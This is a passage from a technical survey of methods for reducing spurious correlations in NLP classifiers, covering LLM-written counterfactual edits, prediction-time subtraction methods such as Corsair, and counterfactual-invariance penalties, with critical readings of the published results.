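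The rows on harmful language come from *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), which compared human edits with those of three programs. ChatGPT changed the post "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the writer has no preference for engineering teachers of either sex, which removes the sexism. Flan-T5, a smaller language model, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to say that men are less willing, which replaces one stereotype with another. Polyjuice, an older program for rewriting sentences, made similarly superficial changes. Across the three programs, 57% of the edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had the wrong label.

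Sen and colleagues trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on several datasets from other sources. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average result, followed by edits from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Edits from the other two programs helped little. The comparison favours human edits in one respect, because reviewers had removed the invalid ones, while the machine edits were used for training unchecked.

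The study also found that ChatGPT changed about 12 words in a sexist post, compared with 2 or 3 for people, so its edits were not minimal. Both people and programs often made a harmless post hateful by adding the name of a group, which strengthens the cue that makes toxicity classifiers flag harmless comments about minorities.

Language models can now check counterfactual examples as well as write them. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines which model to trust as the judge.

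### Edits aimed at known cues

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) combines these steps with newer models. The pipeline starts with the pairs of adjacent words that best predict a label in SNLI. For instance, "Nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Román Jaimes selects these cues from the dataset alone, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava also check that a model relies on a cue before acting on it.

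GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise and leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so the cue appears once with each label. For example, "tall human" almost always appears with the label "neutral", because photo captions seldom mention height. For the hypothesis "A tall human standing", the model inserted "tall" into the premise, which changed the label to "entailment". Two judges, GPT-5 mini itself and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that the change is small, the sentence natural and the label correct, and an edit is kept only if both approve it.

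The judges are instructed in their prompt to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so anyone it doesn't mention is absent. This suits photo captions, but it turns many pairs that would be neutral elsewhere into contradictions. A classifier that learns this convention may do worse on MNLI, where a premise can be a line from a telephone call.

The last step is meant to prevent forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new data. Each round of training mixes 14,631 original pairs and their 14,631 edited versions with a fresh sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs. In the table, consistency is the share of cases in which the classifier gets both the original and its edit right.

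| Training of ELECTRA-Small | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and edits | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then originals and edits, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy on SNLI without reducing consistency. This is an easy way to offset the loss of accuracy that antonym swaps caused on original texts.

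The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the same prompts and judges produced the edits in both the training and the test data. Originals labelled "contradiction" also always become "entailment" and vice versa, and no edit is neutral. A classifier that could recognise GPT-5 mini's style could therefore pass the test without comparing the two sentences, by following a new rule that "nobody is" means "contradiction" after a human premise and "entailment" after a machine-written one. There is no evidence that ELECTRA learned such a rule, but ruling it out would require a test with edits from another source or on another dataset.

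### Better examples or just more of them?

Augmentation makes the training set larger, which can help by itself. Wang and Culotta cut their augmented data back to the original size, and accuracy changed by less than 4 points, so most of the gain on edited texts came from the kind of data rather than the amount. It is less clear whether this holds on other datasets. Dixit and colleagues compared their edits with the same number of other added examples, about 1,700 for film reviews and 9,500 for MNLI. The first three columns show accuracy for a model trained on IMDb reviews, and the last two for one trained on MNLI.

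| Added to the training data | Tweets | Film sentences (SST-2) | Yelp | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 68.2 | 83.8 |
| New examples | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 70.9 | 84.9 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | – | – |
| GPT-3 edits | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 64.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieval | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

For sentiment, machine edits did at least as well as human ones, and retrieval added more than 2 points on tweets and film sentences. The comparison with new examples is less informative. The new examples were real Amazon film reviews, and it is strange that 7% more data of this kind lowered accuracy on film sentences by 11 points.

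The NLI comparison is more believable. Its new examples came from WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. These examples did slightly worse than the guided edits on HANS and slightly better on SNLI, so a machine-written edit helped about as much as a new example with a human label. Huang and colleagues had found the same for human edits.

Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage. They trained RoBERTa on 75,000 examples from their pipeline, and it averaged 79% on three tests from outside SNLI. It averaged 77% after training on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs and 74% after training on all 549,000, so the advantage can't come from having more data. But most of it comes from one test, QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. On the other two tests, which are difficult parts of MNLI, the advantage was about one point.

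The pipeline also starts from SNLI pairs that are ambiguous for a model, and earlier research had suggested that training on such pairs makes models more robust even without edits. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the unedited pairs, so it can't separate the effect of selecting ambiguous pairs from the effect of editing them.

Recent results also differ by language. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* tested classifiers on hand-edited texts. On XNLI, a translated version of MNLI, training on machine edits made classifiers less robust in English, but training on edits in several languages together made them more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. On SIB200, a topic classification dataset, the edits generally helped in all languages. The XNLI results fit the earlier finding that edits help less when pretraining is better, since English makes up most of the pretraining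 text.

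## Subtracting a word's effect at prediction time

Counterfactual inference is meant for finished classifiers, for which editing the training texts is of little use. Without changing the training, it runs the classifier on each new text and on a masked copy that shows only the suspected cue, then subtracts some multiple of the second prediction from the first.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

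The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the influence of a cause into separate routes. A word can affect a prediction directly, because the classifier associates it with a label, or indirectly, through what it contributes to the meaning of the text. Let $Y_{a,x}$ be the classifier's score for a label when both the cue a and the full text x are visible. An asterisk marks a blank, so $Y_{a,x^*}$ is the score with only the cue visible, and $Y_{a^*,x^*}$ is the score with nothing visible. Then

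$$\text{total effect} = Y_{a,x} - Y_{a^*,x^*}, \qquad \text{direct effect} = Y_{a,x^*} - Y_{a^*,x^*}$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{total} - \text{direct} = Y_{a,x} - Y_{a,x^*}$$

The blank score cancels out, and the method predicts the label with the largest indirect effect. Suppose a reviewer calls Spielberg's latest film a letdown. The scores below are invented.

| What the classifier sees | Positive | Negative | Lead of "positive" |
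|---|---|---|---|
| The whole review | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Only "Spielberg" | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ordinary prediction is "positive", with a lead of 0.4. The name has a direct effect of 1.0 on the lead and the rest has an indirect effect of −0.8, for a total effect of 0.2. Subtracting the second row from the first therefore changes the label to "negative".

Full subtraction can also subtract too much. If a favourable review of the same film has a lead of 1.0, subtracting 1.2 means the classifier labels it negative too. Multiplying the subtracted scores by a weight λ makes the two leads 0.4 − 1.2λ and 1.0 − 1.2λ, so both labels are right only if λ is between about 0.33 and 0.83.

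### Corsair's two masked copies

Corsair, which Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021) present in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, subtracts two predictions:

$$c(x) = f(x) - \hat\lambda\, f(\hat x) - \tilde\lambda\, f(\tilde x)$$

Here f(x) is the normal output for the text. In the first copy, $\hat x$, every word is masked, so the output shows which labels the classifier favours without any evidence. Qian and colleagues call this preference label bias. In practice, they replace this copy with the average representation of the training documents.

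The second copy, $\tilde x$, is for keyword bias. A summarisation tool picks out the main content, on average about 62% of the text, and Corsair masks it. The remaining words are mostly function words, particles and some adjectives. This division is crude because it could easily treat "Islam", one of the researchers' examples of a cue, as content. The copy would then hide the word, and the subtraction would leave its effect in place.

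Corsair chooses the two weights by searching values between −2 and 2 for the pair with the best macro-F1 on validation data. Qian and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets, from political news and tweets to shopping queries, with between 2 and 143 labels. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over all 11.

| Base classifier | Plain | With Corsair |
|---|---|---|
| TextCNN, a small neural network | 30.1 | 35.3 |
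| A classifier trained on reweighted examples | 28.5 | 36.0 |
| A classifier trained on oversampled and augmented data | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| RoBERTa | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The weakest classifiers gained the most. More than half of RoBERTa's average gain came from one dataset of economic news, where its score rose from 53.6 to 61.3. On the other ten datasets, its average gain was 0.6 points, and its score fell on two of them.

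Some of these gains may have little to do with trigger cues. The first copy gives the same output for every text, so subtracting a multiple of it only makes the classifier more likely to predict some labels and less likely to predict others. Since macro-F1 weights all labels equally, shifting predictions towards rare ones can raise it even if the classifier uses no spurious cues. Qian and colleagues don't compare Corsair with tuning a threshold for each label.

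They tested each copy separately. For the classifier with reweighted examples, the average was 33.1 without the first copy and 30.1 without the second, so both copies helped. For the classifier with augmented data, the average was 45.3 without the second copy, the same as with no subtraction, and fell to a worse 40.8 without the first. A weight of zero on the remaining copy would have kept the average at 45.3, so the weights in that version must have suited the test data badly.

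Every test set came from the same dataset as the training data, so the cues still predict the label. The search also allows negative weights, which add a cue's effect instead of removing it. The results therefore show that the adjustment improves predictions on data like the training data, but not that it protects against a change in the correlation between cue and label.

Qian and colleagues also measured bias as the distance between the predicted probabilities and an even split over all labels. For RoBERTa, Corsair reduced this distance from 16.1% to 6.6%. But a classifier that is confident and always right would be as far from an even split as possible, so the measure rises with confidence as well as bias.

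Building the subtraction into training doesn't work. When Qian and colleagues trained TextCNN to minimise the error of c(x) instead of f(x), its score converged to that of the plain model. The network can adapt its normal output so that the subtraction gives the right answer while still relying on the cues. The method depends on training the model without the subtraction and applying it only at prediction time.

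### Sentence pairs: what counts as the treatment?

Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing NLU models via causal intervention and counterfactual reasoning*, combine subtraction with backdoor adjustment. They assume that an unobserved confounder influences both the sentences and their labels, and they adjust for it during training. At prediction time, they treat the remaining bias as a direct effect and subtract it, keeping only the indirect effect. Because an unobserved confounder has no recorded values to average over, the adjustment is limited by the quality of the values substituted for them.

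Tian and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on NLI and fact-verification data designed to expose known biases, without losing accuracy on the ordinary test data. This is a harder test than Corsair's, but it covers only cues that were already known.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat et al., 2022) replaces the masked copy with a separate, much simpler model. For NLI, that model is a logistic regression whose only inputs are the share of overlapping words and whether the pair fits either of the two narrower overlap rules in HANS. The paper compares two ways of defining the effect to keep.

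In the first, the treatment is the annotators' habit, such as reusing the premise's words in entailed hypotheses. The method fuses the outputs of the simple model and BERT, then subtracts the fused output that results when a constant replaces BERT's. In the second, the treatment is the model itself, and the question is how the prediction changes when BERT replaces the simple model. The score for each label is then

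$$\text{BERT's output} - c \times \text{the simple model's output}$$

They trained BERT on MNLI, claim verification, and paraphrase detection on pairs of Quora questions, and also used a challenge set for each task. The table covers two of the tasks. It shows accuracy for MNLI and its challenge set, HANS, and macro-F1 for Quora and its challenge set, PAWS, which consists of scrambled paraphrases. "Bias-only" training is the method from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, which already uses a simple model during training.

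| Training | Treatment | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No subtraction | 84.8 | 65.6 | 94.0 | 31.3 |
| Plain | Habit | 84.8 | 66.7 | 94.0 | 32.0 |
| Plain | Model | 84.8 | 68.1 | 93.8 | 35.1 |
| Bias-only | No subtraction | 84.2 | 69.9 | 93.2 | 44.0 |
| Bias-only | Habit | 84.1 | 70.9 | 93.2 | 45.1 |
| Bias-only | Model | 83.9 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 50.7 |

Treating the model as the treatment worked better on both challenge sets. There is a simple reason why the other version does so little on paraphrases. For each label k, it computes

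$$\log\sigma(b_k + m_k) - \log\sigma(b_k + u)$$

where $b_k$ and $m_k$ are the probabilities from the simple model and BERT, and u is the constant. This is positive exactly when $m_k$ is larger than u. With two labels and u = 1/2, only the label that BERT already prefers has a positive score, so the subtraction can never change the decision. The results agree, since plain BERT scored 31.34 on PAWS both with this version and without any subtraction. The gain in the table comes entirely from tuning u.

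Changing the training improved accuracy more than subtraction alone. On HANS, bias-only training raised accuracy by 4.3 points and subtraction raised it by at most 2.5. Combining the two worked best. On fact verification, subtraction raised plain BERT's accuracy by about half a point on two challenge sets of roughly 700 claims each, a difference of three or four claims per set.

HANS is also a favourable test here, because the simple model uses the overlap rules that HANS was designed to test. Even so, most of the problem remained. For pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, subtraction raised the accuracy of bias-only training from 13.8% to 19.8%, while guessing would give 50%.

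Subtraction has the practical advantage of working on models that other people have trained. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues downloaded three NLI models and applied subtraction to them without further training. For a large RoBERTa model, accuracy on HANS rose from 73.1% to 75.1%, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 88.6%.

### Keeping the useful part of a toxic word

In toxicity detection, a swear word is often good evidence, so removing its whole effect lowers accuracy. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, try to keep the part of the effect that depends on context. Their network has three branches, each with its own output:

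- one for the whole sentence,
- one for the suspect words alone, which come from a published list,
- one for a combination of the two, in which an attention mechanism relates the suspect words to the sentence.

All three branches contribute to the prediction during training. At prediction time, the method computes a second output with the first and third branches replaced by constants, so that only the suspect words can change it, and subtracts this from the full prediction. This removes the words' direct effect but keeps their effect through the combined branch. The suspect-word branch shares an encoder with the other two, but its own loss doesn't update the encoder, so that the encoder doesn't learn the word associations directly.

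Lu and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on separate parts of a dataset of about 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. The table shows results for RoBERTa-base in percent. "Identity tweets" are 602 test tweets that contain an inoffensive name for a minority, such as "gay". The false-positive rate is the share of the harmless tweets among these that the classifier flags as toxic.

| Method | Accuracy, all tweets | False positives, identity tweets | F1, identity tweets |
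|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.0 | 8.4 | 90.1 |
| Bias-only training | 92.1 | 6.4 | 87.5 |
| Three branches with subtraction | 94.1 | 2.9 | 85.9 |

Subtraction cut false positives by about two thirds without lowering overall accuracy. A version of the network with only the combined branch, which leaves nothing to subtract, still had a false-positive rate of 7.6%, so the network's design doesn't explain the reduction.

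But F1 on the identity tweets fell by 4 points. Fewer false alarms alone would raise F1, so the classifier must also have missed considerably more of the toxic tweets in this group. F1 also fell with BERT and the larger RoBERTa, though by less than a point for BERT. The method thus kept the useful effect of words on average, but lost some of it on the tweets where fairness was the main concern.

The false-positive rate for tweets with slurs fell from 81% to 71%. Nearly all the reported rates are averages of multiples of 1/14, which suggests that only 14 of the 553 tweets with slurs are harmless. If so, the improvement amounts to one or two tweets.

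Lu and colleagues also tested their classifiers on another dataset, 6,000 sentences that people wrote to try to fool toxicity classifiers. Accuracy rose from 92.2% with plain training to 92.4% with the method, a difference of about 12 sentences. Always answering "harmless" would score 90%. They also report that weighted F1 rose from 81.8 to 86.1, which is inconsistent with the accuracy figures. With 600 toxic sentences out of 6,000, an accuracy of 92.4% implies a weighted F1 of at least 90, and other common ways of averaging F1 don't give 86.1 either. The accuracy figures suggest that the method transfers about as well as plain training.

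Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the word list is another weak point, because its words may not be the ones the classifier relies on.

### When effects add up

Subtraction assumes that the cue shifts the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the text says. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive a condition under which this is exactly true. Let x now stand for only the relevant content of a text, and s for the cue. If x and s are independent of each other among texts with the same label, then

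$$\operatorname{logit} P(y{=}1 \mid x, s) = \operatorname{logit} P(y{=}1 \mid x) + r(s), \qquad r(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid y{=}1)}{P(s \mid y{=}0)}$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that only 5% of the attorneys in the training data are women but 95% of the paralegals are, and that the two jobs are equally common. For women, r(s) is log(0.05/0.95), or −2.9. A biography whose content alone implies an 80% chance of "attorney" then gets 17% if its subject is a woman. Subtracting r(s) restores the 80%.

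An ideal masked copy would give this correction. By Bayes' rule, the label's log-odds given only the cue are r(s) plus the log-odds of the label's base rate. When the labels are equally common, the base-rate term is zero and the right weight is 1. Otherwise, subtracting with a weight of 1 also removes the base rate, which has to be added back if it will be the same when the classifier is used.

The condition fails when a word's effect depends on its neighbours. "Not" makes a review more negative before "good" and more positive before "bad", so no fixed correction works for both. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues note that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models, though earlier work found that they roughly did in a small version of GPT-2.

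Corsair can subtract either raw scores or probabilities, and the two can give different labels. Suppose "positive" leads by 6 in raw score on the whole text and by 3 on the masked copy, and λ is 1.5. Subtracting raw scores leaves a lead of 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the label stays positive. In probabilities, the leads are 0.995 and 0.905, and 0.995 − 1.5 × 0.905 is about −0.36, so the label becomes negative. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so they understate how much stronger the evidence in the whole text was.

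### Weights tuned on the wrong data

Tuning the weight on labelled validation data from the training distribution tends to preserve any cue that works there. In the invented population of 1,000 Twitter users, relying on the word gave better accuracy than ignoring it until the correlation reversed. A search like Corsair's would therefore choose a weight of zero and leave the classifier unprotected against the reversal. Choosing a weight that suits the new setting requires labelled data from that setting, or at least a good idea of how the correlation will change.

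Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues choose c without labels, using the value that brings the simple model's outputs closest to BERT's on the validation data. This mainly equalises the two models' confidence. The tuned value subtracted too little for plain BERT, which scored 68.1% on HANS with it and 70.5% with c = 1. But for a BERT model trained to be less confident on easy examples, c = 1 subtracted far too much. Its macro-F1 was 80.5 on Quora and 42.2 on PAWS, compared with 91.5 and 58.5 with the tuned value.

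Choosing how much to subtract is also a problem with newer models. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to models that process images and text, using one copy of the input for images and one for text, and chooses both weights by F1 on validation data. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answers a model gives as a particular survey respondent with its answers to a neutral prompt. Here too, a stronger correction leaves less bias but is more likely to overshoot.

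### Content-free prompts for large language models

Large language models often assign higher probabilities to certain answers even when the input contains no evidence for them. Contextual calibration (2021) measures this bias with inputs such as "N/A" or an empty string. As described in *RBCorr* (2026), it averages the answer probabilities over these inputs, then divides the probabilities for each real text by these averages. This is equivalent to subtracting logarithms, so it is close to Corsair's correction for label bias. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends contextual calibration to labels of several tokens, after first adjusting their probabilities for length.

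*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, with two labels, this method and several variants all compare the log-odds with a reference point and differ in how they set it. When the reference point is the same for every text, the correction can't change how texts rank, so it can't remove a cue that occurs in only some texts.

Matton and colleagues tested whether a separate content-free correction for each value of the cue solves this. They fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data with a strong correlation between cue and label, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed. In one task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. In the other, they had to judge solutions to maths problems, with the user's stated opinion of the solution as the cue.

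The alternative method edited the cue instead of hiding the content. For each biography, Claude Opus wrote a version for each gender, and the method averaged the predictions. For maths, a simple rule swapped the opinion statement. The table shows the average probability, across models, that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Correction | Biographies, fine-tuned | Maths, fine-tuned | Biographies, not fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned |
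|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Same for every text | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Separate for each value of the cue | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Average over edited texts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The separate correction worked as well as editing on biographies but failed on maths, even though the results of averaging show that the models' answers contained usable evidence. The most likely reason is that an opinion about a solution has a different effect when there is no solution to judge, so the content-free input gives a poor estimate of the cue's effect on a real solution.

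Masked copies of ordinary texts carry the same risk, since a classifier trained on whole sentences has rarely or never seen mostly blank input. *Accurate Use of Label Dependency in Multi-Label Text Classification* (2023) uses one general stand-in for every document instead of constructing realistic counterfactual texts. That is simpler, but it can't reflect how a cue acts in a particular text.

Another option is to mask the cue and keep the content. *COFT* (2026) masks words in a language model's prompt that reveal a person's demographic group, and combines the scores for the original and masked prompts at every step as the model writes its answer.

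Averaging over edits requires knowing the cue and its possible values, and the editor must change nothing else. If the effects of content and cue add up as in the formula, averaging with fixed weights ranks texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue, but the probabilities can still be wrong. The maths and biography tests drew their training and test texts from the same collections, so they tested the method only under a changed correlation, not under changed topics or writing style.

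## Product reviews: why the direction of causation matters

Averaging over edited texts works only if somebody can write the edits. Swapping the gender in a biography is easy, but no simple rule can reverse the opinion in a shoe review while leaving everything else the same. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derived properties that a classifier must have on ordinary data if it ignores such an attribute. Training can then encourage those properties without edited texts. The properties depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

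### Helpful votes and star ratings

Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

with probability 1.

Suppose a shop wants to predict whether readers will vote a review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label and the data are causal. Now suppose the task is to predict a film critic's star rating from the review, and Z is the film's genre. The critic's opinion shaped the words, so the label causes the text and the data are anti-causal. An invariant classifier would give the same rating if "Hugh Grant" replaced "Adam Sandler" in the review.

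Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts, which nobody observes separately. $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that Z doesn't affect, and an invariant classifier can use only this part. $X_Y^\perp$ depends on Z but has no causal link to the label. $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ has causal links to both Z and the label. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. Veitch and colleagues call the association between Z and the label purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about the label once $X_Z^\perp$ and Z are known.

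Z and the label can also correlate without either affecting the other. One reason is confounding. For example, people who buy books may write kinder reviews and vote more generously. The other is selection, where Z and the label both influence which examples enter the dataset. If most romantic comedies attract at least 100 reviews but only excellent horror films do, a dataset limited to films with that many reviews will link genre to rating.

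### Which independence an invariant classifier must satisfy

Veitch and colleagues' theorem gives a condition for three situations. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among examples with the same".

| Data | Condition |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Text causes label, confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label, selection but no confounding, purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

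The theorem doesn't cover causal data with both confounding and selection.

A made-up set of 1,000 reviews shows why the conditions differ. It has 250 reviews for each combination of detailed or brief and positive or negative. Detail makes a review more helpful and sentiment has no effect, but positive reviews get more votes because more of them are about books.

| | Helpful, of 250 positive | Helpful, of 250 negative |
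|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 225 | 125 |
| Brief | 125 | 25 |

A classifier that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review does not use sentiment. It flags half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as $f(X) \perp Z$ requires. But among the helpful reviews, it flags 225 of 350 positive ones (64%) and 125 of 150 negative ones (83%). The label is a common effect of detail and product type, so holding it fixed creates a dependence between them. A penalty that enforced $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ would therefore count against this classifier even though it does not use sentiment.

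With star ratings, the direction of causation is reversed. Suppose 80% of good reviews and 20% of bad ones contain "moving", regardless of genre, and that 80% of romantic comedies but only 40% of horror films get good reviews. A classifier that looks only for "moving" predicts "good" for 68% of the romantic comedies and 44% of the horror films, which violates $f(X) \perp Z$. Among good reviews, it predicts "good" for 80% in both genres.

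When the text causes the label, selection bias again calls for the conditional version of the independence requirement. Whether an example enters the dataset depends on both its label and the spurious attribute. Using only the included examples therefore opens a path from the text through the label to the attribute, and comparing examples with the same label blocks it.

In fairness research, where Z is an attribute such as sex, $f(X) \perp Z$ is called demographic parity and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is called equalized odds. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match invariance to demographic parity when the bias comes from measurement error, to equalized odds when it comes from selection on the label, and to calibration when it comes from selection on the predictors.

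### The penalty and the Amazon experiments

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add λ times a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. With a and a′ drawn from one group's predictions, b and b′ from the other's, and k a measure of similarity,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

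The marginal penalty compares predictions for all texts with Z = 0 to predictions for all texts with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results. A comparison gives zero if predictions are as similar across the two groups as within them. Both penalties require the value of Z, or a stand-in for it, for every training text.

The experiments used BERT trained on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In an artificial test, a coin flip, Z, determined which of two meaningless suffixes was added to very common words such as "the". The label was the star rating, so the data were anti-causal. With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes changed only 1.4% of predicted labels, and accuracy barely fell. The best figure with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to work well reduced accuracy substantially.

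The tests with a natural attribute used sentiment as Z, measured by the star rating. In the causal task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful. In the other task, the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is anti-causal because the product shapes what people write. In both training sets, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the label. Veitch and colleagues then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

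They also varied the correlation in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the correlation reversed, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than guessing. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy under the largest shifts but slightly reduced accuracy when the correlation stayed the same. MNLI is anti-causal because its annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by label and negation, while the marginal penalty did not improve it.

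These results support the theorem, but the researchers created the shifts themselves. For the helpfulness task, they produced the correlation by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so the star rating helped define the label. The shifted attribute was always the one they had penalised, and the Amazon reviews all came from one product category.

A second theorem applies when such a shift changes only the confounding or the selection and each label stays as common as before. The invariant classifier that is most accurate on the training data is then also the most accurate invariant classifier on the new data. For confounded causal data, the theorem also requires that the effects of the text and the confounder on the label be additive.

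A classifier that isn't invariant to genre may still predict better than one that is. Suppose critics call every good horror film "terrifying" and never use the word otherwise. The word then indicates a good review in any population, but a classifier that is invariant to genre must ignore it because its use depends on the genre.

### Independence without invariance

The conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a counterexample that can be adapted to reviews. In the adapted version, a classifier flags long positive reviews and short negative ones, and reviews are equally likely to be long or short whatever their sentiment. The classifier flags half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. Yet changing only a review's sentiment always reverses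 the prediction. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often a prediction would stay the same after such a change.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a classifier is invariant only if Z doesn't affect any of its inputs. If sentiment influences every part of a review, only a classifier that always makes the same prediction is invariant. A classifier with a low MMD therefore still needs to be tested on edited texts, as they did.

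*DISCO: Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning with Conditional Distance Correlation* (2025) gives a result for anti-causal data that is more favourable to the conditional penalty, at the level of averages. It proves that if predictions are independent of the other attributes given the label, two unwanted effects disappear: the label no longer influences the prediction indirectly through those attributes, and no common cause links the label and the prediction. This method is unrelated to the program, also called DISCO, that writes counterfactual examples.

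### Balancing can undo the penalty

Subsampling to balance label and attribute worked well on tweets and hospital notes. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method suits anti-causal data with a purely spurious correlation but can do harm when the data is causal.

Among the 1,000 reviews, half of the positive ones and half of the negative ones are detailed before balancing. If balancing makes helpful and unhelpful reviews equally common within each sentiment, about 40% of the positive reviews and about 60% of the negative ones are detailed. Balancing therefore removes the link between sentiment and votes but creates one between sentiment and detail. A marginal penalty applied to the balanced data would discourage the classifier from using detail, which is the evidence it needs.

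Schrouff and colleagues repeated the helpfulness task with artificial suffixes as the attribute. They compared it with an anti-causal task, recognising whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5 when coloured noise correlates with the answer. In the test data, the attribute and the label were uncorrelated.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (anti-causal) | Correlated | 71.7% | 38.0% |
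| Digits (anti-causal) | Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Helpfulness (causal) | Correlated | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Helpfulness (causal) | Balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing the data was better than doing nothing on both tasks, even where, in theory, it should not be used. But with the marginal penalty at similar strengths, helpfulness models scored higher across the test sets when trained on the original data than on balanced data.

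The penalty has worked less well in practice than the theory suggests. Tan and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier keeps the same expected loss when the hospitals' base rates shift, as long as the overall share of each label stays the same. But in their comparison of training methods, an MMD penalty beat plain training by only about one point in worst-group accuracy and did much worse than downsampling. They observed that the network's representations of the texts still differed by source, and that methods such as MMD don't easily remove this difference.

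### When nobody knows the direction

Choosing a penalty requires knowing the causal direction, and experts disagree about the direction for reviews. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists classifying review sentiment as anti-causal. But a reviewer may list the good and bad points before settling on a rating. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, add a third possibility, in which an annotator reads the review and infers what the writer felt.

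Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to identify the direction of causation using the peak-end rule from psychology, which holds that people judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. They assumed that the review had led to the star rating if the rating was closer to the average over all sentences, and that the rating had come first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one.

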